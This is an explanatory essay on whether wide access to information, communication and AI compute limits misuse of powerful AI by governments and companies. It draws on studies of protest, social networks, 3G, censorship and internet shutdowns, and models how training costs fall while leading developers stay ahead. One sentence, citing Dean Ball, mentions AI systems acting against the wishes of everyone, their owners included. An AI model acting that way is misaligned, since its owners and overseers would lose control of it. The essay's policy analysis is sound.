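# Does wide access to information and computing power limit the misuse of powerful AI?

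## The claim, the counter-claim and the terms they use

People working on artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about whether wide access to information and computing power limits the misuse of powerful AI. Some argue that people who can read freely, communicate and run capable AI of their own will notice when a government, company or leader abuses the technology, and will be able to organise and resist. Others answer that a few companies and states hold the strongest AI and most of the hardware behind it, and may act faster than outsiders can respond.

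A government that wanted to watch and silence its critics used to need a great many people to do it. In an essay for GeekWire (2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni recounts the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that the cost of informants used to limit how much a dictatorship could see, and that AI removes this cost. Etzioni also cites a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* about China. *AI-tocracy* documents a loop in which local unrest leads governments there to buy facial-recognition AI, and the purchases then suppress later unrest.

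People who trust wide access to limit misuse expect the plan to leak and then meet resistance. A journalist would obtain the purchase contracts, use an AI model to sort through thousands of pages overnight, and publish what the cameras are for. The critics would warn one another and change their habits. Courts and foreign newspapers would take an interest, and some of the engineers and police officers needed to run the system would refuse or pass on documents. Sceptics expect the ministry to read the critics' messages faster than the critics can read its contracts, because it runs far more AI on far more hardware. It also employs fewer people who might refuse, because software does the watching. And if the critics depend on a company's AI service or on the national network, the ministry can order their access cut off.

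The Chinese finding fits the sceptics' view better, but it covers only one technology in one country, where the state also restricts the press and the internet. It therefore can't show how the same cameras would affect a public with freer access to information.

### Compute, models and two kinds of access

Compute is the processing power that people use to train and run AI. They often measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Developers first use compute to train a model. During training, a program works through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. Running the finished model is called inference, which also takes compute, and more of it as the amount of work grows. A ministry that uses a model to read every message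 in the country needs vastly more hardware than a retired teacher who asks the same model three questions a day.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a new model inside its own organisation, before or without any public release. Restricted release means that only selected users can use the model, or its most dangerous functions. In both cases, outsiders cannot try the model or functions they are comparing themselves with.

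Most people use a frontier model through a company's service, which costs about $20 a month by Etzioni's figure. The model stays in the company's data centre and answers requests sent over the internet. The company can refuse a request, raise the price or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone may download them, alter them and run them on their own hardware. Nobody can recall a copy that someone else has downloaded. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. News Anyway reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so a person may be free to run a model but lack the hardware to do it. In this debate, the lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and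 its appearance in models that anyone can run.

### Whose misuse, and compared with what

A powerful actor is a government, company, military or leader that already commands far more resources than ordinary people do. Misuse is top-down when such an actor uses AI to repress, deceive or dominate others, or to escape lawful limits. It is bottom-up when individuals or small groups use AI to cause large harm, for example by making a pathogen with a model's help. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and writes there in his own name, objects to both in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He rejects a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, and one in which a single company or an oligopoly controls the economy. Wide access might restrain the oligopoly but might also equip the malicious person, so anyone who recommends it has to weigh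 the risk of bottom-up misuse.

AI systems that act against the wishes of everyone, their owners included, are a further danger. Ball warns against pretending that decentralisation solves it.

The remedy is diffuse access, meaning that many independent people and organisations can get information, communicate, and obtain and run capable AI. A public check is anything that people outside a powerful actor can do to make its misuse of AI less likely, smaller or shorter. Diffuse access constrains top-down misuse if it makes that misuse less likely, smaller or shorter than it would have been with narrower access. This standard is modest, so a surveillance programme that runs for two years instead of ten, or that covers one province because exposure stopped the national version, counts in the claim's favour.

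The standard is also hard to apply, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Abuse in a country with wide internet access does not refute the claim, since the abuse might have been worse without that access. Nor does a successful protest confirm it if the protesters would have won with leaflets. The comparison also has to subtract any help that access gives to those in power, because whatever makes AI cheaper for the public also makes it cheaper for the police.

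Etzioni's distinction between power and access resolves much of the disagreement. He compared the case that AI undermines democracy with the case that it strengthens it, drawing on five books and seven articles, and found that the pessimists were asking who controls AI while the optimists were asking who gets to use it. "Power and access are different questions," he writes, and both camps can be right at once. He gives the example of Shasta Dam in California, where a few owners hold the turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. Similarly, anyone can subscribe to a frontier model, but about half a dozen companies own the weights and the data centres.

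The optimists' evidence in his essay is good evidence about the effects of using AI. Customer-support staff at a large firm became 15% more productive on average with an AI assistant, and the newest and least skilled gained most. When Google DeepMind's researchers tested an AI mediator with 5,734 Britons debating subjects such as Brexit, the groups ended up less divided. But neither team measured whether a powerful actor behaved any better as a result, which is the evidence the claim about misuse needs. The dam comparison also implies that whoever owns the turbines can disconnect a customer, though Etzioni does not say so.

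### The argument in five premises

The case for diffuse access as a limit on the powerful rests on five premises:

1. Informed and connected people notice abuse and can act together against it.
2. They can obtain AI close to what the powerful use.
3. Having that AI protects them.
4. Their refusal still costs the powerful something.
5. Nobody can withhold their access, outrun it or withdraw it before the check works.

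Premise 1 covers the journalist with the contracts and the critics who warn one another. Premise 2 is about whether they have good enough AI and enough hardware to keep up with the ministry, which depends partly on the lag. Premise 3 is separate because a model that picks faces out of a crowd may help the police a great deal and the crowd hardly at all, even when both have it. It depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. Premise 4 relies on the cooperation check, meaning that a ruler is limited by needing soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to help. Premise 5 is about timing, because exposure, lawsuits and strikes take weeks or years and may come too late to keep the critics out of prison.

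These premises support two separate arguments. Premises 1 and 4 make up the older one, which doesn't require the public to have AI, since people noticed abuses and refused to cooperate long before computers existed. The newer argument, that people can defend themselves with their own AI, depends on premises 2 and 3. If one argument fails, a defender of wide access can still rely on the other. Both fail, however, if a powerful actor moves too fast for people to respond.

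This is why many sceptics accept that connected people notice a lot. They mainly dispute that the public's AI will be comparable, that the public's refusal to cooperate will keep hurting those who misuse AI, and that its access will last. They doubt the public's AI will be comparable because of cost. Developers have made models more capable by spending more on compute, data and electricity, and only a few can afford to develop the most capable ones. If one of those few keeps its best model for internal use, the public does not know how far behind it is.

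Ball makes the clearest case about refusal. He argues that a state's hold on force has always depended on the support of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, and on taxes from the work of people willing to pay them. He cites David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. Autonomous weapons and policing systems could replace soldiers and police, software could replace officials, and revenue from data centres could replace taxes on labour. People might then still vote but have, in his words, "only a small seat at the negotiating table". Ball presents this as a possibility ("may soon", "perhaps") and offers no measurement of how far automation has gone. He wants the balance that the American founders looked for, in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest, rather than the widest possible spread of power.

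There are several objections to relying on lasting access. A government can keep chips from some buyers, as American export controls already do, or forbid its citizens to use certain models. News Anyway reports that some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3. A company can close users' accounts. An actor with a large enough lead might not need to restrict anyone's access, because it could achieve its aim before the public's tools caught up.

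Each premise depends on different facts, so each can fail on its own. In a country with a free press where citizens can use only the AI that one firm sells, people would notice abuse but lack comparable AI of their own. In another country, everybody could run the same open-weight model, but it could be much better at tracking people than at hiding them. In a third, the public could have good AI that protects it until the network goes down during a coup. Showing that one side is right about chip prices therefore does very little to settle the question of police loyalty. "Close to" and "something" in the list are also matters of degree, and access could restrain a provincial governor but make no difference to a superpower.

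### From muskets to models

The idea that cheap tools favour the public is older than AI. Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that hardly anyone in print was asking how difficult the new weapons were to make. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because workshops almost anywhere could produce it, and that each advance after the rifle had favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and three in 1945.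 He expected the bomb to continue this trend, because only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to make it.

Orwell offered this as a rule of thumb with exceptions, and he did not test it. His qualifications have held up at least as well as the rule. He wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it", which is the worry behind premise 3. He thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism, so he also saw the danger of bottom-up misuse. He noted that people had expected radio to bring nations together but governments had used it to seal them off from one another, which casts some doubt on premise 1.

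AI fits his scheme badly. Training a frontier model is a huge undertaking, like building a battleship, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and running thousands of copies at once is expensive again.

Defenders of wide access cite the personal computer as a real example of an expensive machine becoming cheap. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, tells the story in *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory that he wrote after rereading Steven Levy's book *Hackers*. In the 1960s, computers were large machines from companies such as IBM, and many on the American left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. The "hardware hackers" of California shared the left's distrust of the establishment but loved the technology. They believed that small, cheap computers could liberate people, and their movement led to the Apple II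 and the personal computer.

Barak thinks AI is now moving in the opposite direction. He cites scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers add compute, data and power, and concludes that AIs are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. He says concentrated power could be the "default path", but insists that legislators and institutions can choose otherwise. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he includes the AI itself. He also describes how bottom-up misuse, or the fear of it, can lead to top-down misuse. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy years, and American security agencies later faced real terrorists, but he judges in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. His contrast with the 1970s holds for the largest systems, but it does not cover how fast a given level of ability becomes cheap enough for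 everyone, which is what mattered to the hackers.

OpenAI began with the same hope. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it might be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. That December the two became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. Its founding announcement, as reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) does not include the word "safely".

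Altman and Musk explained their reasoning at the time in an interview with Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one for many AIs and one for a small number, and that many was probably good. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, rather than belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and contain the bad ones by collective force, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said the really bad situation would be a single overwhelming AI that went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands, with nothing to counteract it.

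Altman's answer assumes premises 2 and 3, that the many AIs are roughly as strong as Dr. Evil's and that they can stop an attack about as easily as he can launch one. His only argument for either was the comparison with human society. Alexander objected at once that open publication would let the most careless developer set the pace.

Altman has discussed the subject often, but his emphasis has shifted. In a July 2024 newspaper article, quoted by Fortune (2024), he warned that authoritarian nations would use AI to "cement and expand their power", and he proposed an American-led AI that "opens access". He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry much more about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He raised that concern again in *Our principles* (April 2026), where he wrote that a handful of companies could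 hold the power of the future, or people could hold it "in a decentralized way". He added that access is not enough and that democratic processes must govern the key decisions about AI. In July 2026, while 32 companies and organisations were asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, he told the *Relentless* podcast that the fight of the moment was over "AI authoritarianism or liberty", News Anyway reported.

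His warning of 23 August 2026, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, contains more of an argument. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, reports him as saying that fear of losing control of AI could itself lead to concentrated control, because frightened people will "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, who favours stronger regulation. Barak describes the same mechanism, and it is plausible, but the argument also serves the interests of Altman's company, which sells access to AI and would prefer fewer restrictions.

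Altman's idea of access has changed more than his worry has. In 2015 he told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be open source and available to everyone. Today the company keeps its most powerful models closed, though Wheatley notes that it released two open-weight models in 2025. The Decoder observed that the April principles offer the public the use of powerful AI but do not mention a variety of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still speak of decentralisation. Altman has since partly answered this point. "I believe in pluralism," he said on Raj Shamani's podcast, according to NDTV, adding that it would not be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology. In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), an account of the same conversation, he suggests that people leave to build rival laboratories because they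 trust only themselves with something so consequential.

Several rival companies are better protection than one, since a user turned away by one can try another. But they could all turn the same user away at once if a government told them to. Altman also says in his principles that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Someone with a downloaded model could keep using it during such a period, without depending on what the company still allowed account holders to do.

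## Information and connections as a check on power: the mechanism and the record

Premise 1 is that informed and connected people notice abuse and can act together against it. Researchers can test this with about two decades of data on mobile phones and social networks.

Exposing an abuse restrains a powerful actor only if several other things happen. Someone has to learn of the abuse, and then other people have to learn of it and know that they aren't the only ones, since few will act if they expect to be alone. Enough of them then have to protest, strike, sue or vote, and their actions have to deprive the actor of something it wants to keep. The process can fail at any of these steps, and a technology that helps with one may not help with the next. For example, if a million people read a leaked surveillance contract but each resents it only in private, the ministry that signed it will carry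 on as before.

### How a crowd forms, or fails to

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives the standard account of the middle steps. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In his example of a riot, a radical has a low threshold because he gains a lot from rioting and loses little if arrested. People with a threshold of zero, the "instigators", will riot even if no one else does. Respectable citizens have more to lose, and may wait until 80% or 90% of the group has joined.

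If 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, all of them will join an uprising. The person with threshold 0 acts first, the person with threshold 1 joins after seeing one other person act, the person with threshold 2 joins after seeing two, and so on. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two people acting. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A pollster who asked both groups about their grievances could hardly tell them apart, even though everyone acts in the first group and only one person acts in the second.

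Real crowds are probably less sensitive to such small changes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals in the model behave reduces this sensitivity, presumably because someone who joins on a whim can fill a gap in the sequence.

A less fragile example shows the effects of publicity and censorship more clearly. Suppose that ten of the 100 people will act alone, and that each of the other 90 will join after seeing a certain number of participants, from 1 for the first person to 90 for the last. If everyone can see everyone, all 100 end up taking part. If a censor hides half of the participants, the ten instigators look like five, so five people join, then a few more, and the crowd stops growing at 19. If nobody can see anyone else, only the original ten act. The censor changes what people know about one another without changing their opinion of the government.

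Publicity can also change the thresholds. News of a massacre lowers them by making people care more about acting, while the fear of arrest raises them. If that fear adds 9 to the threshold of each of the 90, all 100 people still turn out, but if it adds 10, only the instigators do. AI surveillance could deter protest this way by making the police more likely to identify each person who comes.

An internet shutdown may have two opposite effects. It hides participants from one another, but everybody notices it. Suppose nobody can see anyone else, and the shutdown makes 20 of the 90 angry enough to act alone. Thirty people then turn out, more than the 19 under partial censorship.

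### What phones and a social network did to protest

Comparing connected places with unconnected ones reveals little about cause, because a city full of discontented students is likely to have both more internet users and more protests. The best studies therefore use cases where some places got more access for reasons unrelated to politics.

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses an accident in the history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's dominant social network, to estimate how VK affected the protests of December 2011, which followed fraud in a parliamentary election, across 625 cities. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students to join through a university forum. Those students drew in friends and relatives at home. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to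 the university while Durov was there had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students several years earlier or later made no such difference.

"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" reported that a 10% increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had seen protests before the network existed, in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, so the result probably doesn't just reflect VK being more popular in cities already prone to protest.

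Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova later discovered that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. Once they corrected these, two of their control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg, became almost perfectly correlated, and the statistical link between Durov's fellow students and VK use became too weak to support the method. Their *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) uses driving distances instead, which restores the link. In the new estimates, a 10% increase in VK users raises the probability of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by 18%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 2 to 12 points and 1% to 50%. A plain comparison of cities with the same controls gives an increase in probability of only about half a point. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but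 its size is still uncertain.

VK seems to have worked by making protests easier to organise rather than by turning people against the government. Activists set up VK groups for almost every city that had a protest. VK's effect on protests was larger in bigger cities, where it is harder to coordinate, and protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both. The effect also appeared only above a certain level of use, as one would expect if people wait for others to join. VK posts about politics were on average neutral or favourable to the authorities. Where more people used the network, pro-government parties and candidates did slightly better if anything, although the corrected estimates of this are imprecise.

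A complication for threshold models is that some people may be less inclined to protest when they expect others to, because they can leave the protesting to them, as Davide Cantoni and colleagues suggested in 2019. News of a big turnout might then keep people at home. Practical help with times and meeting places should increase attendance either way.

None of this measures whether the protests hurt the government, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election the following March. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) also warn in a later summary, *Social media and protest participation*, that the result may not hold elsewhere. The 2011 protests were unexpected, so the Russian government had no time to prepare. A government that knows what a social network can do may censor posts about collective action or flood the network with its own material.

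Mobile phones in Africa had a similar effect under narrower conditions. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) matched local phone coverage to records of protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. To isolate the effect of phones, they used differences in lightning, much as the VK study used Durov's classmates. Storms damage phone equipment, so areas with more lightning got coverage more slowly. Lightning had no relation to protest before phones arrived, which suggests that it affected protest only through the phones.

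Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. *Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary of their work in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the measure of protest. The effect was especially strong in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Using surveys of individuals, the researchers attributed about half of the effect to better information about the economy and half to coordination, because people with phones responded more to whether their neighbours were protesting.

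These phones mostly made calls and sent texts, so people needed very little technology to find one another. But they also needed a reason to protest, which the phones did not provide. Everyone feels a recession, and many people witness a stolen election. The public would have much less evidence if a company quietly used an unreleased model to manipulate officials.

### What people learn, and whether they look

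The largest study of information is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019). Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first on which people could comfortably browse the web and share video from a phone. Guriev and his colleagues combined data on the spread of 3G with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and checked the results with the lightning method.

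Over the decade, 39% of the people in an average region gained access to 3G. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. Confidence in the local police did not change, which was expected because people can judge them without the internet.

Where governments censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online but did not reduce their approval of those in power. Where the internet was uncensored but the government controlled newspapers and television, approval fell more than elsewhere, since the phone had become the main independent source of news. The number of phones or connections is therefore a poor measure of the access that premise 1 requires.

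People also learned true things. When corruption came to light, for example through the leaked Panama Papers on offshore companies, residents of regions with 3G revised their opinion of the government more than others did. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. If 3G had merely spread resentment, it would have lowered approval there too.

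Some governments did lose votes because of the new information. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Populist parties of the right and left gained from this, but other opposition parties did not. Guriev and his co-authors had no data to test how much false stories contributed. They describe both a 2017 YouTube exposé of the corruption of Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, and the false stories that spread on WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 campaign in Brazil. Medvedev kept his post for nearly three more years, and Russians who had watched the film could not vote him out. European voters could punish a government, though not always for something it had done.

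People may also fail to look for information that is available to them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. Some students were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news. They kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially, but they passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people could get round it.

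Most students in that experiment did not use the access they had, although optimists tend to assume that people will. But a temporary nudge had lasting effects, which a sceptic who concludes that the Chinese public is content has to explain. Low demand may partly result from censorship, because people who have never seen good independent reporting do not know what they are missing.

The Chinese authorities seem to have worried more about coordination than about criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in a study published in *Science* in 2014. They opened accounts on many Chinese social media sites, randomly submitted different texts and recorded which ones the censors removed. The censors generally let through criticism of the state and its leaders but removed posts about events that might bring people together in the streets. In Granovetter's terms, people could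 voice their grievances but couldn't see how many others were joining in. The censors may well use different criteria now, more than a decade later. But the finding is consistent with the Russian one, because the censors were suppressing the kind of coordination that VK made possible.

### When governments close the channel

A government that finds selective censorship too slow or too easy to evade can cut people off from the internet altogether. Access Now, a digital rights group, counts these shutdowns with partner organisations. Its latest annual report, *When repression meets resistance*, lists 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* notes that the group found shutdowns in 28 countries in 2016. Myanmar's military regime imposed 76 of the 2025 shutdowns, and authorities in India, a democracy,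 imposed 65.

The number of shutdowns depends on the definition. Access Now counts blocks on particular platforms as well as complete blackouts. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker listed only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries from January 2025 to early 2026. Access Now's higher count is still incomplete. Access Now records 20 shutdowns by Russia in 2025, but says emerging information points to hundreds or thousands of disruptions there that it has yet to verify.

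Conflict was the most common trigger, accounting for 125 of the 313 shutdowns. Seventy shutdowns coincided with grave abuses such as killings and torture. Shutdowns make it harder for anyone outside to find out about abuses in time, but we cannot conclude from this overlap that they made the abuses possible, since a government about to shoot demonstrators has several reasons to cut off their phones.

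Shutdowns are evidence both for and against premise 1. Governments would hardly impose them if connected citizens posed no threat. But the Internet Society estimates that all the shutdowns it tracked over 12 months cost the affected countries a total of about $83 million in lost output, which is very little for a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

Nepal and Iran made such a decision a few months apart, with very different results. In early September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because their owners had not registered with it. Young people already angry about corruption protested on 8 September, and police killed at least 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on 9 September. The ban was widely unpopular, but it hid very little because the internet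 stayed on and TikTok, which had registered, still worked.

Iran's government went much further. On 8 January 2026, during protests that had begun over the collapse of the currency, it cut almost the whole country off from the internet. Security forces killed large numbers of protesters, and the government was still in power at the end of the month. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, warned that month that governments had imposed blanket internet shutdowns in several countries facing major demonstrations, according to UN Geneva's *UN warns rising internet shutdowns digital blackouts spread* (2026).

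Two cases cannot establish that a partial shutdown backfires and a full one works, though the threshold model allows for it. A ban on apps angers people without hiding them from one another, while a blackout does both. But Nepal and Iran also differed in almost everything else. Nepal had competitive elections and a fairly free press. Iran had security forces that kept shooting, and they may have mattered more than the blackout.

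Tanzania falls between the two. The authorities imposed a five-day blackout around the October 2025 election. The activist Maria Sarungi, quoted by Access Now, says that security forces shot and killed thousands of people under its cover. Citizens filmed the killings, and she and others got the material out in small batches during the blackout. After it ended, the recordings became central to the record of the crackdown. Election observers publicly condemned the shutdown, which Access Now says they had never done before, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also spoke out. So the blackout delayed exposure but did not prevent it. However, the delay came when the information could have warned people to stay away or brought others out to help them, and later condemnation does little harm to a government that has kept power.

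People are finding ways around internet blackouts, and governments are trying to block those too. Satellite internet, for example, has become essential in several conflicts. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024.

### Whether protest still works

Large protests can still fail, and by one measure nonviolent revolutions now fail more often. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), found that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, down from 65% in the 1990s. Armed revolutions did worse, at 8%. Chenoweth partly attributes the decline to movements relying heavily on street demonstrations, which they can now organise quickly online, and less on strikes and patient organisation, which put more pressure on a government.

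The decline fits the VK result well. If social networks make it easier to gather a crowd, then a crowd is weaker evidence of commitment than it used to be, and a ruler can more safely wait for it to disperse. But easier organising could also lower the success rate without reducing the number of successes, because people would launch more campaigns, including many that would once have seemed hopeless. Chenoweth's standard is also much stricter than the one that matters for diffuse access. She counts a movement as successful only if it removes a government or wins independence, so a surveillance programme that a ministry quietly scales down after a week of marches would not count.

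### Bremmer's two revolutions

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks that technology has shifted from favouring open political systems to favouring closed ones. In a 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, republished as *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed, consolidated political systems*, he returns to a curve he drew two decades ago relating a country's openness to its stability. He argued that mature democracies were stable because they were open, consolidated autocracies were stable because they were closed, and countries in between were the most likely to become unstable. At that time, the internet and cheap communications were giving citizens information and connections, and this decentralisation favoured open systems.

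In Bremmer's account, a centralising "data revolution" then reversed the gains. Platforms grew more valuable as more people joined, so a few came to dominate, and they collected data on all their users. The governments and companies with the most data could watch people and influence what they saw and did. Bremmer expects AI to strengthen this trend until closed systems become more stable than open ones. He proposes open-source AI as a remedy, citing Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building a model for civic use on top of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He concedes that open-source AI could also help malicious users.

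The essay offers examples, such as the retreat of the Arab Spring and the suppression of the press in Hungary and Turkey, but no measurements. The studies of phones and social networks support parts of its argument. In Russia, the social network that helped people protest may also have increased support for the government. Censorship cancelled the political effect of 3G, so a state that controls what people can see online can adopt the technology without that effect.

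These findings fit less well with a clear-cut reversal. The 3G surveys run from 2008 to 2017, well into the period when Bremmer thinks the reversal happened, yet the effect on approval stayed fairly stable. In Europe, the spread of 3G also reduced the vote for populist governments, whose leaders are the kind Bremmer worries about.

The studies would also miss most of what a central government gains from a technology, which is where his argument is strongest. They compare places that got the technology with places that did not, or got it later. This works well for measuring what a phone does for its owners, but it cancels out whatever affects all regions equally, and a government that can suddenly read messages and track movements can do so across the whole country. A 3G mast could make citizens in one province better informed while helping to strengthen the state everywhere, and only the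 first change would show up. The studies therefore provide reliable evidence that connections help citizens, but they do not show whether connections help citizens more than they help rulers. Their data also end before citizens or rulers had today's AI.

### What premise 1 needs

Premise 1 is true under conditions that many countries meet only in part. One condition is that people want the information. They did in African recessions and after the Russian election, but most of the Beijing students did not until somebody encouraged them. Misuse of AI may be a harder case, since much of it could happen inside a ministry or a company's data centre, where few people would see it and even fewer would feel its effects immediately.

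Communication channels also have to stay open, especially those people use to find one another. If a censor allows complaints but deletes the time and place of a march, people can stay informed but cannot gather. A blackout only has to last for the days in which a crowd would have formed. Evidence that arrives a week later may be useful in court, but it is too late to help the crowd form.

Finally, the actor has to care about what the public can do to it. European governments lost votes. A company can lose customers, or lose engineers to a rival. A ruler who does not face real elections has less to fear from an informed public, unless the people he depends on to keep order are part of that public.

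## How AI capability spreads, and why the leaders can stay ahead

Premise 2, that people can obtain AI close to what the powerful use, is more likely to be true of how good their AI is than of how much of it they can run, because a few companies and states own most of the hardware. Good AI reaches more people because training is getting cheaper and some developers give their models away.

### Cheaper for everyone, the leader included

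*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of the effects of falling costs. It expresses performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and p is a direct measure of how well the trained AI model does its task, such as how accurately it predicts the next word of a text. The function f reflects how many computing operations the hardware provides per dollar and how much performance the algorithms get from those operations. Engineers keep improving both hardware and algorithms, so f rises over time.

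As f rises, the price of any given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which is the performance effect. The two always occur together because they describe the same change. A training method that lets a university train a model as good as last year's best also lets the richest laboratory train a better one.

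The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance has fallen sharply. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that the cost falls threefold every year. An actor with $1 million would have to wait about 4.2 years for the cost to fall a hundredfold (the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 3). If the cost fell sixfold every year, the wait would be about 2.6 years.

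The leader gains from the same progress. Effective compute is spending multiplied by how much further each dollar now goes, and progress increases that multiplier equally for both actors. If both budgets stayed the same, the leader would always have 100 times as much effective compute as the small actor. If the leader triples its budget every year while the small actor's stays the same, the ratio triples every year.

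| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | Small actor's budget | Leader's budget | Leader's effective compute as a multiple of the small actor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $100 million | 100 |
| 1 | $33 million | $1 million | $300 million | 300 |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million | $900 million | 900 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1 million | $2.7 billion | 2,700 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $1 million | $8.1 billion | 8,100 |

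By the time the small actor reaches today's capability, the leader has about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the small actor, and the gap in resources has grown even as access has spread. The leader's model is not 10,000 times as good, because AI models usually improve less with each extra dollar.

All these rates are assumptions. The assumed tripling of the budget roughly matches what OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms for recognising images halved the compute needed every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given performance about 3.6-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute language models needed for a given performance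 halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall in compute each year. With better algorithms alone, the small actor might therefore wait anywhere from less than three years to nearly eight.

More recent rates of efficiency improvement are hard to establish because the leading developers now publish little about their methods. Moonshot AI provides one of the few public figures, claiming that Kimi K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

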